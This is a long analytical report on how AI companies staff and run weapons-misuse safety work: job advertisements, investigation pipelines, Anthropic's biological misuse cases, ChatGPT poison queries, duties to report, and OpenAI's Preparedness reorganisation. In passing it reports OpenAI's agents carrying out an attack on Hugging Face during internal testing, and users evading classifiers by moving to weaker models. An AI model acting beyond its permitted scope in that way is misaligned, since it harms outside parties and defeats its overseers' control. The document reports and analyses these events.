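A job advertisement is good evidence that a company has named a harm, decided what work to do about it and budgeted for someone to do that work. Its description of the duties is usually fairly reliable too, because a new employee would soon notice if the job were completely different.

A job advertisement doesn't prove that anyone took the job. Anthropic's chemical weapons post was in the news in mid-March and on a job board six weeks later. Perhaps the company hadn't found anybody, wanted a second person, or had filled the post while the board kept running the advertisement. OpenAI's researcher post was closed by August, which could mean that the company had hired someone or had decided not to fill it.

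A vacancy can also mean that a team is shrinking. When an experienced analyst resigns, the company advertises for a replacement, and outsiders can't tell that post from a new one. A company with no advertisements might have a full team or no team at all.

The posts are hard to count from their titles. Anthropic's CBRN-E manager job also appears on a second board as *Threat Intelligence Manager, Chemical, Biological, Radiological, Nuclear, and Explosives and Advanced Weapons*, so it could be counted twice. On OpenAI's careers page, which at one point listed 817 jobs, a search for "weapons" in the titles would have missed a data scientist for Preparedness, a model policy manager for national security and a cyber lead for "Critical Harm Operations".

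Job advertisements are weakest as evidence of how much authority a hire will have. Neither OpenAI's advertisement for a threat modeler nor Anthropic's for a nuclear scientist mentions the power to stop a release. OpenAI's uses the common recruiting word "own" to describe the hire's responsibility for its approach to frontier risks, but the listed duties are to forecast, advise and explain. Anthropic's scientist contributes to assessments that inform release decisions.

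### What 32 salaries cost

If all 32 openings paid $245,000 to $285,000, their salaries would total $7.8 million to $9.1 million a year. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That is about $7.4 million an hour, so a year of these salaries would equal a little over an hour of revenue. Some of the posts pay more, but even at $455,000 each, the total would be $14.6 million, or about two hours of revenue.

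These numbers are a poor measure of Anthropic's whole safety effort. They exclude current employees, equity, outside testers, the computing power that runs the classifiers, and the sales Anthropic loses when it blocks a customer's request.

Anthropic told Axios that it employs hundreds of people dedicated to safety. If that means 300 people earning $300,000 on average, their salaries would total $90 million a year, or 0.14% of revenue. For 900 people, the total would be $270 million, or 0.4%. Both headcounts fit "hundreds", so the estimated cost could vary threefold.

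The word "safety" is just as vague, since it could cover both researchers who study whether models deceive their developers and analysts who remove child abuse material. Anthropic's statement doesn't show whether ten people or 200 work on weapons risks.

The Western Journal's *Anthropic's Job Openings Reveal the AI Threats Coming Next*, an opinion piece, compares the hiring to Microsoft's response to its security problems in 2002. Microsoft stopped new work by 8,500 developers and spent more than $200 million retraining them. That is over 20 times the annual cost of the 32 salaries, not counting the work those developers would otherwise have done.

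A company can retrain thousands of programmers in security, but there aren't thousands of chemical weapons specialists to hire. Beyond a certain point, this shortage matters more than the budget, so it would be unfair to conclude from the small sum that Anthropic is doing too little.

### Are the job titles publicity?

The Next Web's *Anthropic's job ads read like a threat assessment* presents the hiring as Anthropic's answer to critics who call it a doomsayer, and says the company is spending "mid-six-figure salaries" to prove it means what it says. Only the manager's pay is close to that. The nuclear analyst's maximum pay is a little over half the manager's.

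The Western Journal similarly argues from the manager's salary that companies don't pay nearly half a million dollars to prepare for dangers they consider imaginary. This would be persuasive for a small firm, but Anthropic takes in that much revenue in less than four minutes, and good publicity could be worth far more.

Anthropic was already advertising for a *Safeguards Senior Analyst, Bio Harms* by February 2025, more than a year before the BBC story, which makes it less likely that the company chose such titles to attract journalists. Much of the text also describes routine work that would do little for publicity. The cyber analyst, for example, has to keep decisions consistent across review queues, report errors in the detection models and know how to query a database.

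Anthropic says it names the exact harm to reach the right specialists, which is a more convincing explanation. An expert in radioactive materials would have no reason to open an advertisement for a "trust and safety analyst." OpenAI seems to have come to the same view, since its general "Researcher, Preparedness" post became one for "Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks," with the same pay in one later copy. The company had also used "Biology/CBRN" in the title of an engineering post in 2025.

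A job title can help recruit people and also bring useful publicity. The Western Journal points out that Anthropic has commercial reasons to welcome the attention, but the company would need the analysts anyway.

### Weapons experts inside a private company

Technology researcher Stephanie Hare objected to the March posts for a different reason. She was concerned that companies are handling sensitive weapons knowledge without any international rules for this use of AI.

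Hiring these specialists adds to the risk, because they produce documents that an engineer without their background could not. A terrorist who stole those documents might find them more useful than the chatbot. A threat model for a chemical attack has to set out how a person would obtain and use the weapon, and a good test needs questions that a real attacker would ask, often with the correct answers.

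Anthropic counts familiarity with the Chemical Weapons Convention in an applicant's favour. The treaty bans chemical weapons, but it binds governments and does not deal with how an AI company should test a model. US export controls affect the companies more directly. OpenAI says its researcher may need access to controlled technical data, so it restricts the job to US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. The controls limit who can see the data, but they are one country's law and give other countries no say in how OpenAI uses it.

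Hare is right about the gap, but keeping weapons experts out is the wrong way to close it. A chemist can tell when an answer goes beyond a textbook, which most engineers can't do. Without the chemist, the company would still have the model but nobody able to judge its answers. Her objection is a better argument for rules on how companies store, share and destroy this material, and for letting outsiders check that companies follow them.

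The Next Web complains that the companies building the dangerous capability also decide how to contain it. Amodei shares some of this concern, since he ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after hostile states. Hiring more experts does not fix this, because they report to the same executives.

### Recruiting from government

For decades, most people working to prevent chemical or nuclear attacks were employed by governments, national laboratories or international agencies, and Anthropic now looks for staff there. For the chemical weapons post, it mentions experience with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency and national laboratories. In 2025 it wanted a nuclear scientist who knew the programmes of the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and had perhaps worked on military operations against weapons of mass destruction.

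Anthropic prefers candidates for the CBRN-E manager job to have an active Top Secret clearance. A company can't issue one, and people normally get it to work on government secrets, so a candidate who has one probably comes from a government agency or a contractor. The clearance could also make it easier for officials to talk to the manager.

Governments will struggle to compete on pay. The manager could earn up to $455,000, while the president of the United States earns $400,000.

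Axios concludes that talent is flocking to the private sector instead of government. The demand is clear, but there is much less evidence of how many people have moved. The Next Web reports that fewer than one in 100 people with PhDs in AI go into government, but that statistic is about where AI graduates start their careers. Neither it nor the job advertisements can show whether nuclear or chemical weapons specialists are leaving government for AI companies, or how many have left.

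Even small losses could matter, because governments need some of the same people to check what the companies claim. Britain's AISI has advertised for a software engineer to work on chemical and biological risks, on the same jobs board where Anthropic advertised for a CBRN-E manager. If AISI can't fill such posts, it will have to rely more on the companies' own tests.

Companies can also get expert help without hiring people away from government, as Anthropic did when NNSA staff tested Claude. But this depends on good relations with the US government, while an expert employed by Anthropic can keep working during a political dispute.

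The government loses some independence when that expert leaves. A specialist at AISI or the NNSA can compare models from several companies, whereas one who joins Anthropic will mostly see Anthropic's.

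## How does a team investigate a suspected weapons case?

An investigation usually starts when an automatic filter flags a conversation. An analyst reads it, and if it looks serious, investigators examine what else the user has been doing. They then judge whether the user is curious, doing legitimate research or trying to make a weapon. The company may ban the user, tell the authorities or change its safeguards, and in a serious case it may do all three.

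Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a short outline of the team's procedure, says the company also finds misuse through intelligence partners and public sources.

### From flag to decision

An enforcement analyst who specialises in one kind of harm is usually the first person to read a flagged conversation. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Bio Harms* and *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Chem & Explosives Harms* (2026) advertise posts much like the nuclear analyst's. Anthropic says the biology analyst also looks for new patterns across the platform and runs the process for escalating cases.

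A pharmacology student, a crime novelist and a poisoner might all use the same words to ask how a plant poison affects the heart. The analyst would learn more from the rest of the account's history, which might contain months of questions about a thesis on heart drugs, or a week of questions about when a particular neighbour eats lunch.

Anthropic expects its CBRN-E investigators to do this wider search. They use database queries and code to trace how users behave over time, and compare what they find with publicly reported weapons programmes. They then work with the policy and enforcement teams to decide whether a user broke the rules.

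Two Russian cases in Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), show why investigators need the wider search. In one, a procurement manager used Claude to buy goods for what were probably government and defence customers. Each request looked mundane because it concerned price quotes, tender documents or suppliers. In the other, a group was building software for attack drones. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group, but eight of them were used only for ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer looking at any one of those eight alone would have found nothing wrong.

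The hardest step is judging what the user intends. Anthropic wants its CBRN-E threat intelligence manager to lead a case personally when the answer depends on scientific judgment. Investigators can ask what the work would produce, who is paying for it, whether the user seems to have access to a laboratory, and whether they are hiding their identity. Each of these clues can have an innocent explanation. For example, someone who hides their location may live in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

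The user may not know whether their own work supports a weapons programme. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and Anthropic notes that most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist in such a programme could describe the work honestly and still mislead an investigator.

If the team decides that someone has broken the rules, it normally bans their accounts. When Anthropic writes that it "disrupted" a conventional weapons operation, it means it banned every account it could link to the people involved. A ban is quick, but it alerts the suspect and stops the company from seeing what that account would have done next. The company may do better to talk to the police first if they might want to follow the suspect.

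The findings should also improve the filters. Anthropic says it has used lessons from its investigations to improve its safeguards, and it recently introduced new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. It also wants the manager to replace broad screens for harm with signals specific to each kind of weapon. Real attempts are so rare that broad screens flag far too many innocent people.

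### Ten attempts in 100 million conversations

Suppose users have 100 million conversations with a chatbot, and ten of these are real attempts to get help with a weapon. A filter that catches 95% of the real attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else would produce about 100,000 false alarms.

To cut that number, the company runs the flagged conversations through a second filter that keeps 95% of the real attempts and 1% of the false alarms. Analysts read what is left. Suppose they recognise 90% of the real attempts they see and wrongly pass 2% of the innocent conversations to investigators.

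| Stage | Real attempts remaining | Innocent conversations remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10 | About 100 million |
| After the first filter | 9.5 | About 100,000 |
| After the second filter | 9 | About 1,000 |
| After the analysts | 8 | About 20 |

An analyst who spends 12 minutes on each conversation can review 40 a day, so the thousand or so reviews take about 25 analyst-days. Without the second filter, the analysts would need 2,500 days. A small improvement in the filters can therefore save more analyst time than a large round of hiring would add. A small decline matters as much, because a second filter that kept 2% of the false alarms instead of 1% would double the analysts' work.

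The number of analysts the company needs depends on how quickly conversations arrive. If users have 100 million conversations in a month, one full-time analyst and some part-time help could read all the flagged ones. If users have that many in a day, the company needs 25 analysts on duty every day, which takes 35 employees working five-day weeks, not counting cover for holidays. So outsiders can learn little from a team's size unless they also know how many conversations it has to review.

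The investigators would get about 28 cases, eight of them real. If each case takes one person a week, the work would take that person more than half a year. Few specialists know enough about weapons to do it, so it makes sense to use the analysts' time to save the specialists' time.

The work is also hard to do well. About one in 112 conversations that reach an analyst is a real attempt, so each analyst sees one roughly every three working days. An analyst who cleared every conversation without reading it would be right 99% of the time, so a manager can't judge analysts by their overall accuracy and has to test them with planted cases or have a second person check their decisions.

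Innocent researchers get many of the false alarms, because people who ask for recipes or holiday plans will almost never trigger a weapons filter. If one million of the 100 million conversations are about biology, and all the false alarms occur in those, the first filter flags one biology conversation in ten. If it also blocks the answers it flags, a biologist who has 500 such conversations a year will have answers blocked in about 50 of them.

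The second filter spares most of these people a human review, but one biology conversation in a thousand still reaches an analyst. If the errors are independent, the biologist has about a 40% chance of having at least one conversation read by an analyst over a year. This loss of privacy may be justified if it helps catch someone who is making a weapon, but it falls mostly on people whose work is useful.

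The example optimistically assumes that a real attempt that gets past the first filter's test is still easy for the second filter and the analysts to recognise. A careful attacker will try to look innocent at every stage, so the system will probably catch clumsy attempts but miss skilled ones. The example is also pessimistic, because a real project would probably involve many conversations and the team needs to catch only one.

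### Anthropic's five biological cases

Anthropic's September report covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026 and describes five cases in biology. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence that its products may have been misused for biological weapons. It does not assert that any of the researchers involved intended harm. It withholds their names, institutions and countries, partly because it is unsure of their aims, according to the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

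The first case shows the procedure most fully. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property, which could help people develop vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous. The application described the researchers as civilians, but a military research institute was to do the work.

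Anthropic's staff investigated because of where the work would take place, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application. They found a platform that let dozens of life scientists access AI models in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Some had links to military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI companies affected.

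The operator returned to Claude within days. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit some of its written results. Anthropic is still banning accounts linked to the platform. The investigation did teach the company a lot about who was using its models.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic concluded that the work involved a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, and that the research group probably had physical samples of the virus. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of request on stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, from its weakest class of models. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was mostly clerical.

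Anthropic counts this as a success for its safeguards, and they probably did reduce the harm. But the researcher still got weeks of help with planning and data analysis on a project that alarmed Anthropic. Anthropic provided this help and also made the estimate that it was limited.

The third case was a grant application about how orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox, escape the immune system. A user got Claude Opus 5 to draft the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifier did not block the work, which focused on weakening the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it.

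The fourth and fifth cases involved venoms and toxins that could lead to new medicines or to poisons. In the fifth, the researcher told Claude to describe some of the biological agents vaguely in official progress reports. The classifier did little to impede either project, because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons, and these were trained scientists working on new compounds.

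Anthropic banned the accounts in the last two cases for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude, so it did not have to decide whether the research alone was dangerous enough to justify a ban. In a supported country such as the United States or Britain, it would have to make that difficult judgment, and a scientist who asked the same questions might still have an account.

*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WDBO, reports that Anthropic had blocked each malicious activity it identified, which makes the safeguards sound more effective than they were. Anthropic did ban the accounts, but Claude had already given help in at least four of the five biological cases.

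David Stiefel, a biosecurity expert at the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), welcomed the disclosure. In NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026), he argues that public debate about AI risk has lacked evidence from real use, and that there is now clear evidence that some people will try to misuse these systems. He is right that publishing the cases is valuable, but the biological ones are weak evidence of attempted misuse, because nobody has shown that these scientists wanted a weapon. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that a biological threat is imminent.

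The report describes a much clearer weapons case from Yemen, where a group used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all of them. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and when the test apparently failed, its members returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Their activity is hard to explain innocently, but a guided rocket is a conventional weapon, so the case provides little evidence about whether Claude could help someone cause a pandemic.

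### How companies choose the cases they publish

Companies publish the cases they find most interesting. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. Publishing these cases is a sensible way to warn other companies about new methods, but readers can't use them to estimate how common misuse is.

The reports don't give the number of real attempts or the total amount of use, so readers can't calculate the rate of misuse. The companies also don't know how many attempts they missed, and a company that improves its detection may report more cases even if misuse is falling.

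Anthropic did publish a larger study of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. But it selected only banned accounts that it had enough detail about to analyse the attackers' techniques. An attacker who tried one thing and gave up would be less likely to be included, so the cases in the study probably look more advanced than the average.

In a 30-day search of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. This is the closest thing to a count in biology, and it is useful because it includes the harmless cases. But it covers only institutions that Anthropic already considered worrying, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users ask for help with a weapon.

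Anthropic argues that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often unsophisticated, and says it chose to report the subtler cases. The report's five biological cases therefore concern working scientists, several with state support. But Anthropic's main reason for stronger safeguards in 2025 was that a model might help people with only basic training. The report contains almost nothing about those people, so it isn't evidence for or against that fear.

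Other companies' threat reports contain even less about biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's October 2025 report covered hacking, scams, influence campaigns and surveillance. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) presents more cases and notes that people usually combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts, and may use several AI models for different parts of an operation.

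Reports that a user writes or edits with a model can reveal more than a direct request for something forbidden. In one of the February cases, ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). But the user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, which showed OpenAI's investigators a much larger effort. Anthropic learned about its fifth biological case in a similar way, from progress reports that a researcher wrote with Claude.

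Google and Microsoft have published threat reports too. Anthropic cites a Google tracker on attempts to copy the abilities of AI models, and a July 2026 Microsoft report on a hacking campaign whose methods matched those in one of Anthropic's own cases. Google and Microsoft also run email and cloud services, so their investigators can sometimes see an attack as well as the AI use behind it. This helps more in hacking cases than in cases where the important evidence is in a laboratory.

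Reports on scams, influence campaigns and hacking show that investigators can link accounts, identify groups and work with other companies, but they are a poor guide to whether the same teams can recognise a weapons project. Hacking victims may find that someone has stolen their data, and scam victims complain when they lose money, so investigators often learn whether they were right. A biological weapons project might have no victims until it succeeds, so an investigator may never find out that they cleared a dangerous researcher or banned a harmless one.

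### Weapons and poison queries to ChatGPT

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal provided some of the missing evidence about less skilled users. It reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons, and that the chatbot had answered some of them. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) says that experts reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". The instructions were at the level of a high school student.

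OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the queries concerned poisons. Poisoning a relative is murder, but it harms too few people to count as catastrophic misuse. An accurate answer is also only one part of making a weapon. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, most beginners failed even with good equipment and AI help.

It is also unclear how many of these people meant harm. Pearl thinks the newspaper strongly implies that the queries came from real use, not OpenAI's own exercises, but ordinary users can test a chatbot out of curiosity. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, the newspaper found that people had sent such requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok as well. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) notes the same uncertainty about similar queries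 to other companies' chatbots.

The newspaper also described a disagreement over GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relays the claim that OpenAI had internally rated the model as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals would hinder health researchers.

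OpenAI's public statement at the release was more cautious than that description of its internal view. It said it was treating the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, as it had with ChatGPT agent, and that it again had no definitive evidence of the capability.

A company can have good reasons to lower a precautionary rating, such as better tests showing that a novice still can't do much with the model. The bad answers don't settle whether the rating should be lowered, because they show that the safeguards failed, while the rating concerns what the model can do. But a lower rating can also mean weaker safeguards, and it would have been odd to weaken them in autumn 2025 if employees were still finding answers that should have been blocked.

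OpenAI did not explain the lower rating in the replies that Pearl and IBTimes UK reported. The company said it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. It banned the users but did not notify the authorities. OpenAI says it reports conversations to law enforcement when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm.

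### Should companies have to tell the authorities?

US law does not generally require AI companies to report users who ask about weapons or poisons, so the companies set their own standards. OpenAI's standard requires a threat to be imminent, which makes it poorly suited to weapons cases. Unlike someone who threatens to attack a school tomorrow, someone who has started to learn how to make a pathogen may be months away from hurting anyone, so a company using this standard could consider the threat credible and still not report it.

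OpenAI seems to refer few cases of any kind. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, another summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, puts the usual number at 15 to 30 a year. In discussions about violent users, not weapons programmes, staff wanted to alert the authorities more often, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. If OpenAI had referred just 200 of the people who asked about weapons and poisons, that would have been more than six times the upper end of its usual yearly range.

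An automated system at OpenAI flagged conversations with a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Futurism (2026) relays a report that employees urged the company's leaders to warn the police, and that the leaders chose not to. Nobody can know whether a warning would have prevented the attack, but the police might have known things about this person that OpenAI did not.

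There is a good argument for a duty to report. The company sees the questions, while other people may know about purchases, threats or earlier crimes, and this information may not look serious until someone puts it together. Banning the person doesn't combine this information, and they can move to another chatbot or to a model that runs on their own computer.

Companies also have a reason not to report a case. When a chatbot has given someone accurate instructions, referring the user to the authorities also reveals the company's own failure. A voluntary system therefore relies on companies to report the cases that embarrass them most. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that it is uncomfortable for AI companies to make value judgments for a whole society without democratic oversight. A legal duty to report would at least let legislators set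 the standard.

The main argument against a duty to report is privacy. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, fears and violent thoughts, and some would stop if they thought the police might read the conversation. A parent whose child has swallowed something needs to ask about poison at once. Researchers would worry that routine work could put their names in a police file, and some might move to models that nobody monitors.

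A duty to report could also overwhelm the authorities with useless reports. If missing a real case brings a large fine and reporting an innocent person carries no penalty, companies will report almost everyone. In the invented example, a law that covered every conversation left after the second filter would produce about 1,000 reports on innocent people and nine on real attempts. Police would have to repeat the analysts' work while knowing less about biology and the system that flagged the conversations.

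It is also unclear whom a company should tell about a user abroad. Several of the scientists in Anthropic's report had state support, so their governments probably already knew about the work. Anthropic shared its findings on the chikungunya case with authorities, but it withheld names from the public because identifying the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm. Reporting a user to a foreign police force could also put that user at risk.

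These objections apply much more strongly to automatic reporting than to a narrow duty to report. A law could require a report only after trained staff have investigated and found a credible attempt to make a weapon, whether or not an attack is imminent. In the example, the authorities would get at most 28 reports, and probably far fewer, because the investigators would clear many of the 20 innocent people. The law could also require companies to publish how many cases they reviewed, banned and referred, without names. These counts would show the scale of the problem better than another set of unusual cases would, with little loss of privacy.

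The AI Incident Reporting Act, which members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would require the most advanced developers to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days. A company can report a failure of its safeguards without identifying the person who found it. Such a report might have been enough for most of the hundreds of people who asked ChatGPT about weapons and poisons, and the company might have given police the names of only those whom investigators believed were serious.

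## What happens when a safety team is moved or broken up?

In July 2026, OpenAI reorganised its work on catastrophic risk and put separate leaders in charge of biological and cyber dangers. The company denies that this ended Preparedness, the team that had assessed those dangers since 2023. Preparedness is the best documented case of a safety team changing leaders, though there is much more public information about who managed the work than about whether it got worse.

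### Preparedness from 2023 to July 2026

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in October 2023 to assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe and to design protections. In 2024, OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to a job on AI reasoning that included related safety work, according to Rogelberg (2025), *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*.

Another senior OpenAI official responsible for catastrophic risk stepped down in spring 2025. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that Sandhini Agarwal had by then led the Safety Advisory Group, the committee that advises on releases, for two months. A spokesperson said she was in effect running all governance work, including decisions about which protections a model needed. A former employee complained to Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that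 they could never tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it.

OpenAI did not advertise publicly for a new head of preparedness until December 2025. The post was apparently vacant that July, when the company first treated a model as High in biology and the framework's stronger protections began to apply.

Rogelberg gives the job's pay as $555,000 a year plus equity, while Tang's *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* gives that figure as the top of a range. Either way, $555,000 was only about a fifth more than the $460,000 OpenAI was offering its best-paid Preparedness researchers a month later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that the job would be stressful. He wanted someone to work out how defenders could use a model's hacking skills without attackers doing the same, how to release biological capabilities,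 and how to run self-improving systems safely.

On 3 February 2026 Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, would take the job. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes Altman calling him "by far the best candidate". Scandinaro wrote that there was a lot of work to do and not much time.

Then the management above him changed. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July after two years in a role that included the preparedness tests. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI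 had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

According to Fortune (2026), Heidecke left a few weeks before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, so the merger of safety and research can't have been a response to the public outcry.

His departure is also weak evidence of a retreat from safety, because many other executives were leaving. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports a "spate of departures" from the safety and alignment teams. Press accounts from that summer name three senior people with jobs in safety, ethics or the long-term future: Heidecke, the ethics chief Chloé Bakalar and the chief futurist Joshua Achiam. The same accounts name at least seven from products, science, sales and operations who had left or stepped back since April.

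### Did OpenAI disband the team?

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, just under six months after Scandinaro's appointment. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risk, and nobody appeared to have lost a job (relayed in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

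The reported motive was streamlining, according to Dent's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (2026). OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Greg Brockman, its president, explained the restructuring more favorably. He is quoted in CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* as saying it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

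An OpenAI spokesperson then rejected the central claim, telling Constantin's publication, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) shows that OpenAI gave the same statement to a second outlet. Constantin added the denial to her article and admitted that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

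Several outlets ran the story, but they all repeated the Financial Times report, so their coverage adds no evidence. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in denying that it closed a safety team days after admitting to a serious safety failure.

In both accounts, different people are in charge of biological risk and cyber risk. OpenAI added that these people report to Jain, which nobody has challenged. The accounts differ on whether the people who do this work still form a team.

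The disagreement over whether a team was disbanded could be mostly about what "disbanded" means. Suppose a company keeps the name Preparedness for three groups that sit in different departments and share a boss two levels up. The company could say it had not disbanded the team, while a reporter who heard that the members no longer had a common manager or common meetings could say it had, and both would be telling the truth.

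A detail in OpenAI's August statement supports the newspaper's story. In December, Altman wanted a single head of preparedness to deal with cyberattacks, biology and self-improving systems. In August, OpenAI listed the same three subjects with a leader for each, all reporting to the head of safety, and did not mention a head of preparedness. If Scandinaro still coordinated the three, naming him would have been the easiest way to rebut the story. Advertisements for jobs in Preparedness were still online in July and August, which is weak evidence against the story.

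The disagreement has also drawn attention away from an earlier change that nobody disputes. Since July, the safety teams have reported to an executive who is also responsible for research. This affects the teams' independence whether or not Preparedness remains a team.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is an example of the conflict this can cause. OpenAI let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, examine some of its records. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, reports that Glaese wanted to make sure outsiders could not view the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, feared that METR would get too little access. METR conducted a limited inquiry. Both worries are reasonable, but an executive responsible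 only for safety would have had less reason to worry about intellectual property.

### Three earlier closures

OpenAI has closed other teams whose remit included safety, but none of them focused mainly on misuse. Superalignment, which it shut in May 2024, worked on how to keep control of AI systems smarter than people. AGI Readiness advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities). Misuse was at most one of its concerns. Mission Alignment promoted the company's mission among staff and the public and did not deal with misuse.

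So counting all four closed safety teams would exaggerate how often OpenAI has reorganised its defences against weapons and cyberattacks. Superalignment is still a useful comparison because OpenAI justified the team's closure in almost the same terms. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes the company's plan for "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts".

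By then, both of the team's leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his researchers had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised them 20% of its total. Even with its own name, famous leaders and a public promise of resources, the team had lost out to other projects well before the integration.

Altman and Brockman replied that OpenAI did not yet know when its models would meet the safety bar for release, and that it was fine if meeting the bar delayed them, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Two years later, months before the Hugging Face attack, two other employees reportedly warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. This time, however, the executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move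 fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) describes the letter from members of Congress that gives this account, citing the New York Times. OpenAI did delay parts of Astra in August, but only after the attack.

### One team or several?

People who favour a central team want someone to assess all the risks together. Suppose three specialists will each approve a new model if it adds no more than a 2% chance of a severe attack in their own field. Each estimates 1.9% and approves. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one severe attack is about 5.6%, but none of them was asked to judge that combined risk.

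A head of safety could easily do that sum, but it is harder to know whether the three estimates are comparable. The cyber estimate might come from hundreds of attempts to break into a test network, and the biological one from four experts' opinions. Someone who works on both can notice that the biological estimate is much less reliable, which someone who receives only a one-page summary from each field would probably miss.

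A central team can also handle risks that nobody else is responsible for. In its August statement, OpenAI named leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks. It did not mention nuclear weapons or planning physical attacks, although its July advertisement for a threat modeler included attack planning. A plot that combines two fields, such as hacking a laboratory to obtain its research, could also be left with nobody responsible for it.

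The other argument for a central team is independence. A cyber specialist will find it awkward to ask for another month of testing if their manager has to deliver the model by October. But Preparedness was never fully independent, because it was part of a larger safety department and the chief executive could always overrule its advice.

The first argument for putting safety work in development teams is that specialists can raise objections earlier. A specialist who works with the people training a model can object to a dataset or an experiment months before a separate team would receive the nearly finished model and could recommend a delay or more filters. Early objections matter more now that models have become dangerous before release. The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, so even a perfect check just before launch would have come too late. OpenAI's framework also requires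 safeguards during development once a model is Critical, and a team that doesn't work closely with the developers would probably struggle to judge them.

Specialists inside development also know the model better. That helps when time is short, and Obsolete mentions a Financial Times report from 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. With only days, a tester who already knows how a model behaves can go straight to its worrying abilities, while a newcomer spends the first day getting the tools to run. (OpenAI answered questions about that report by pointing to its updated framework.)

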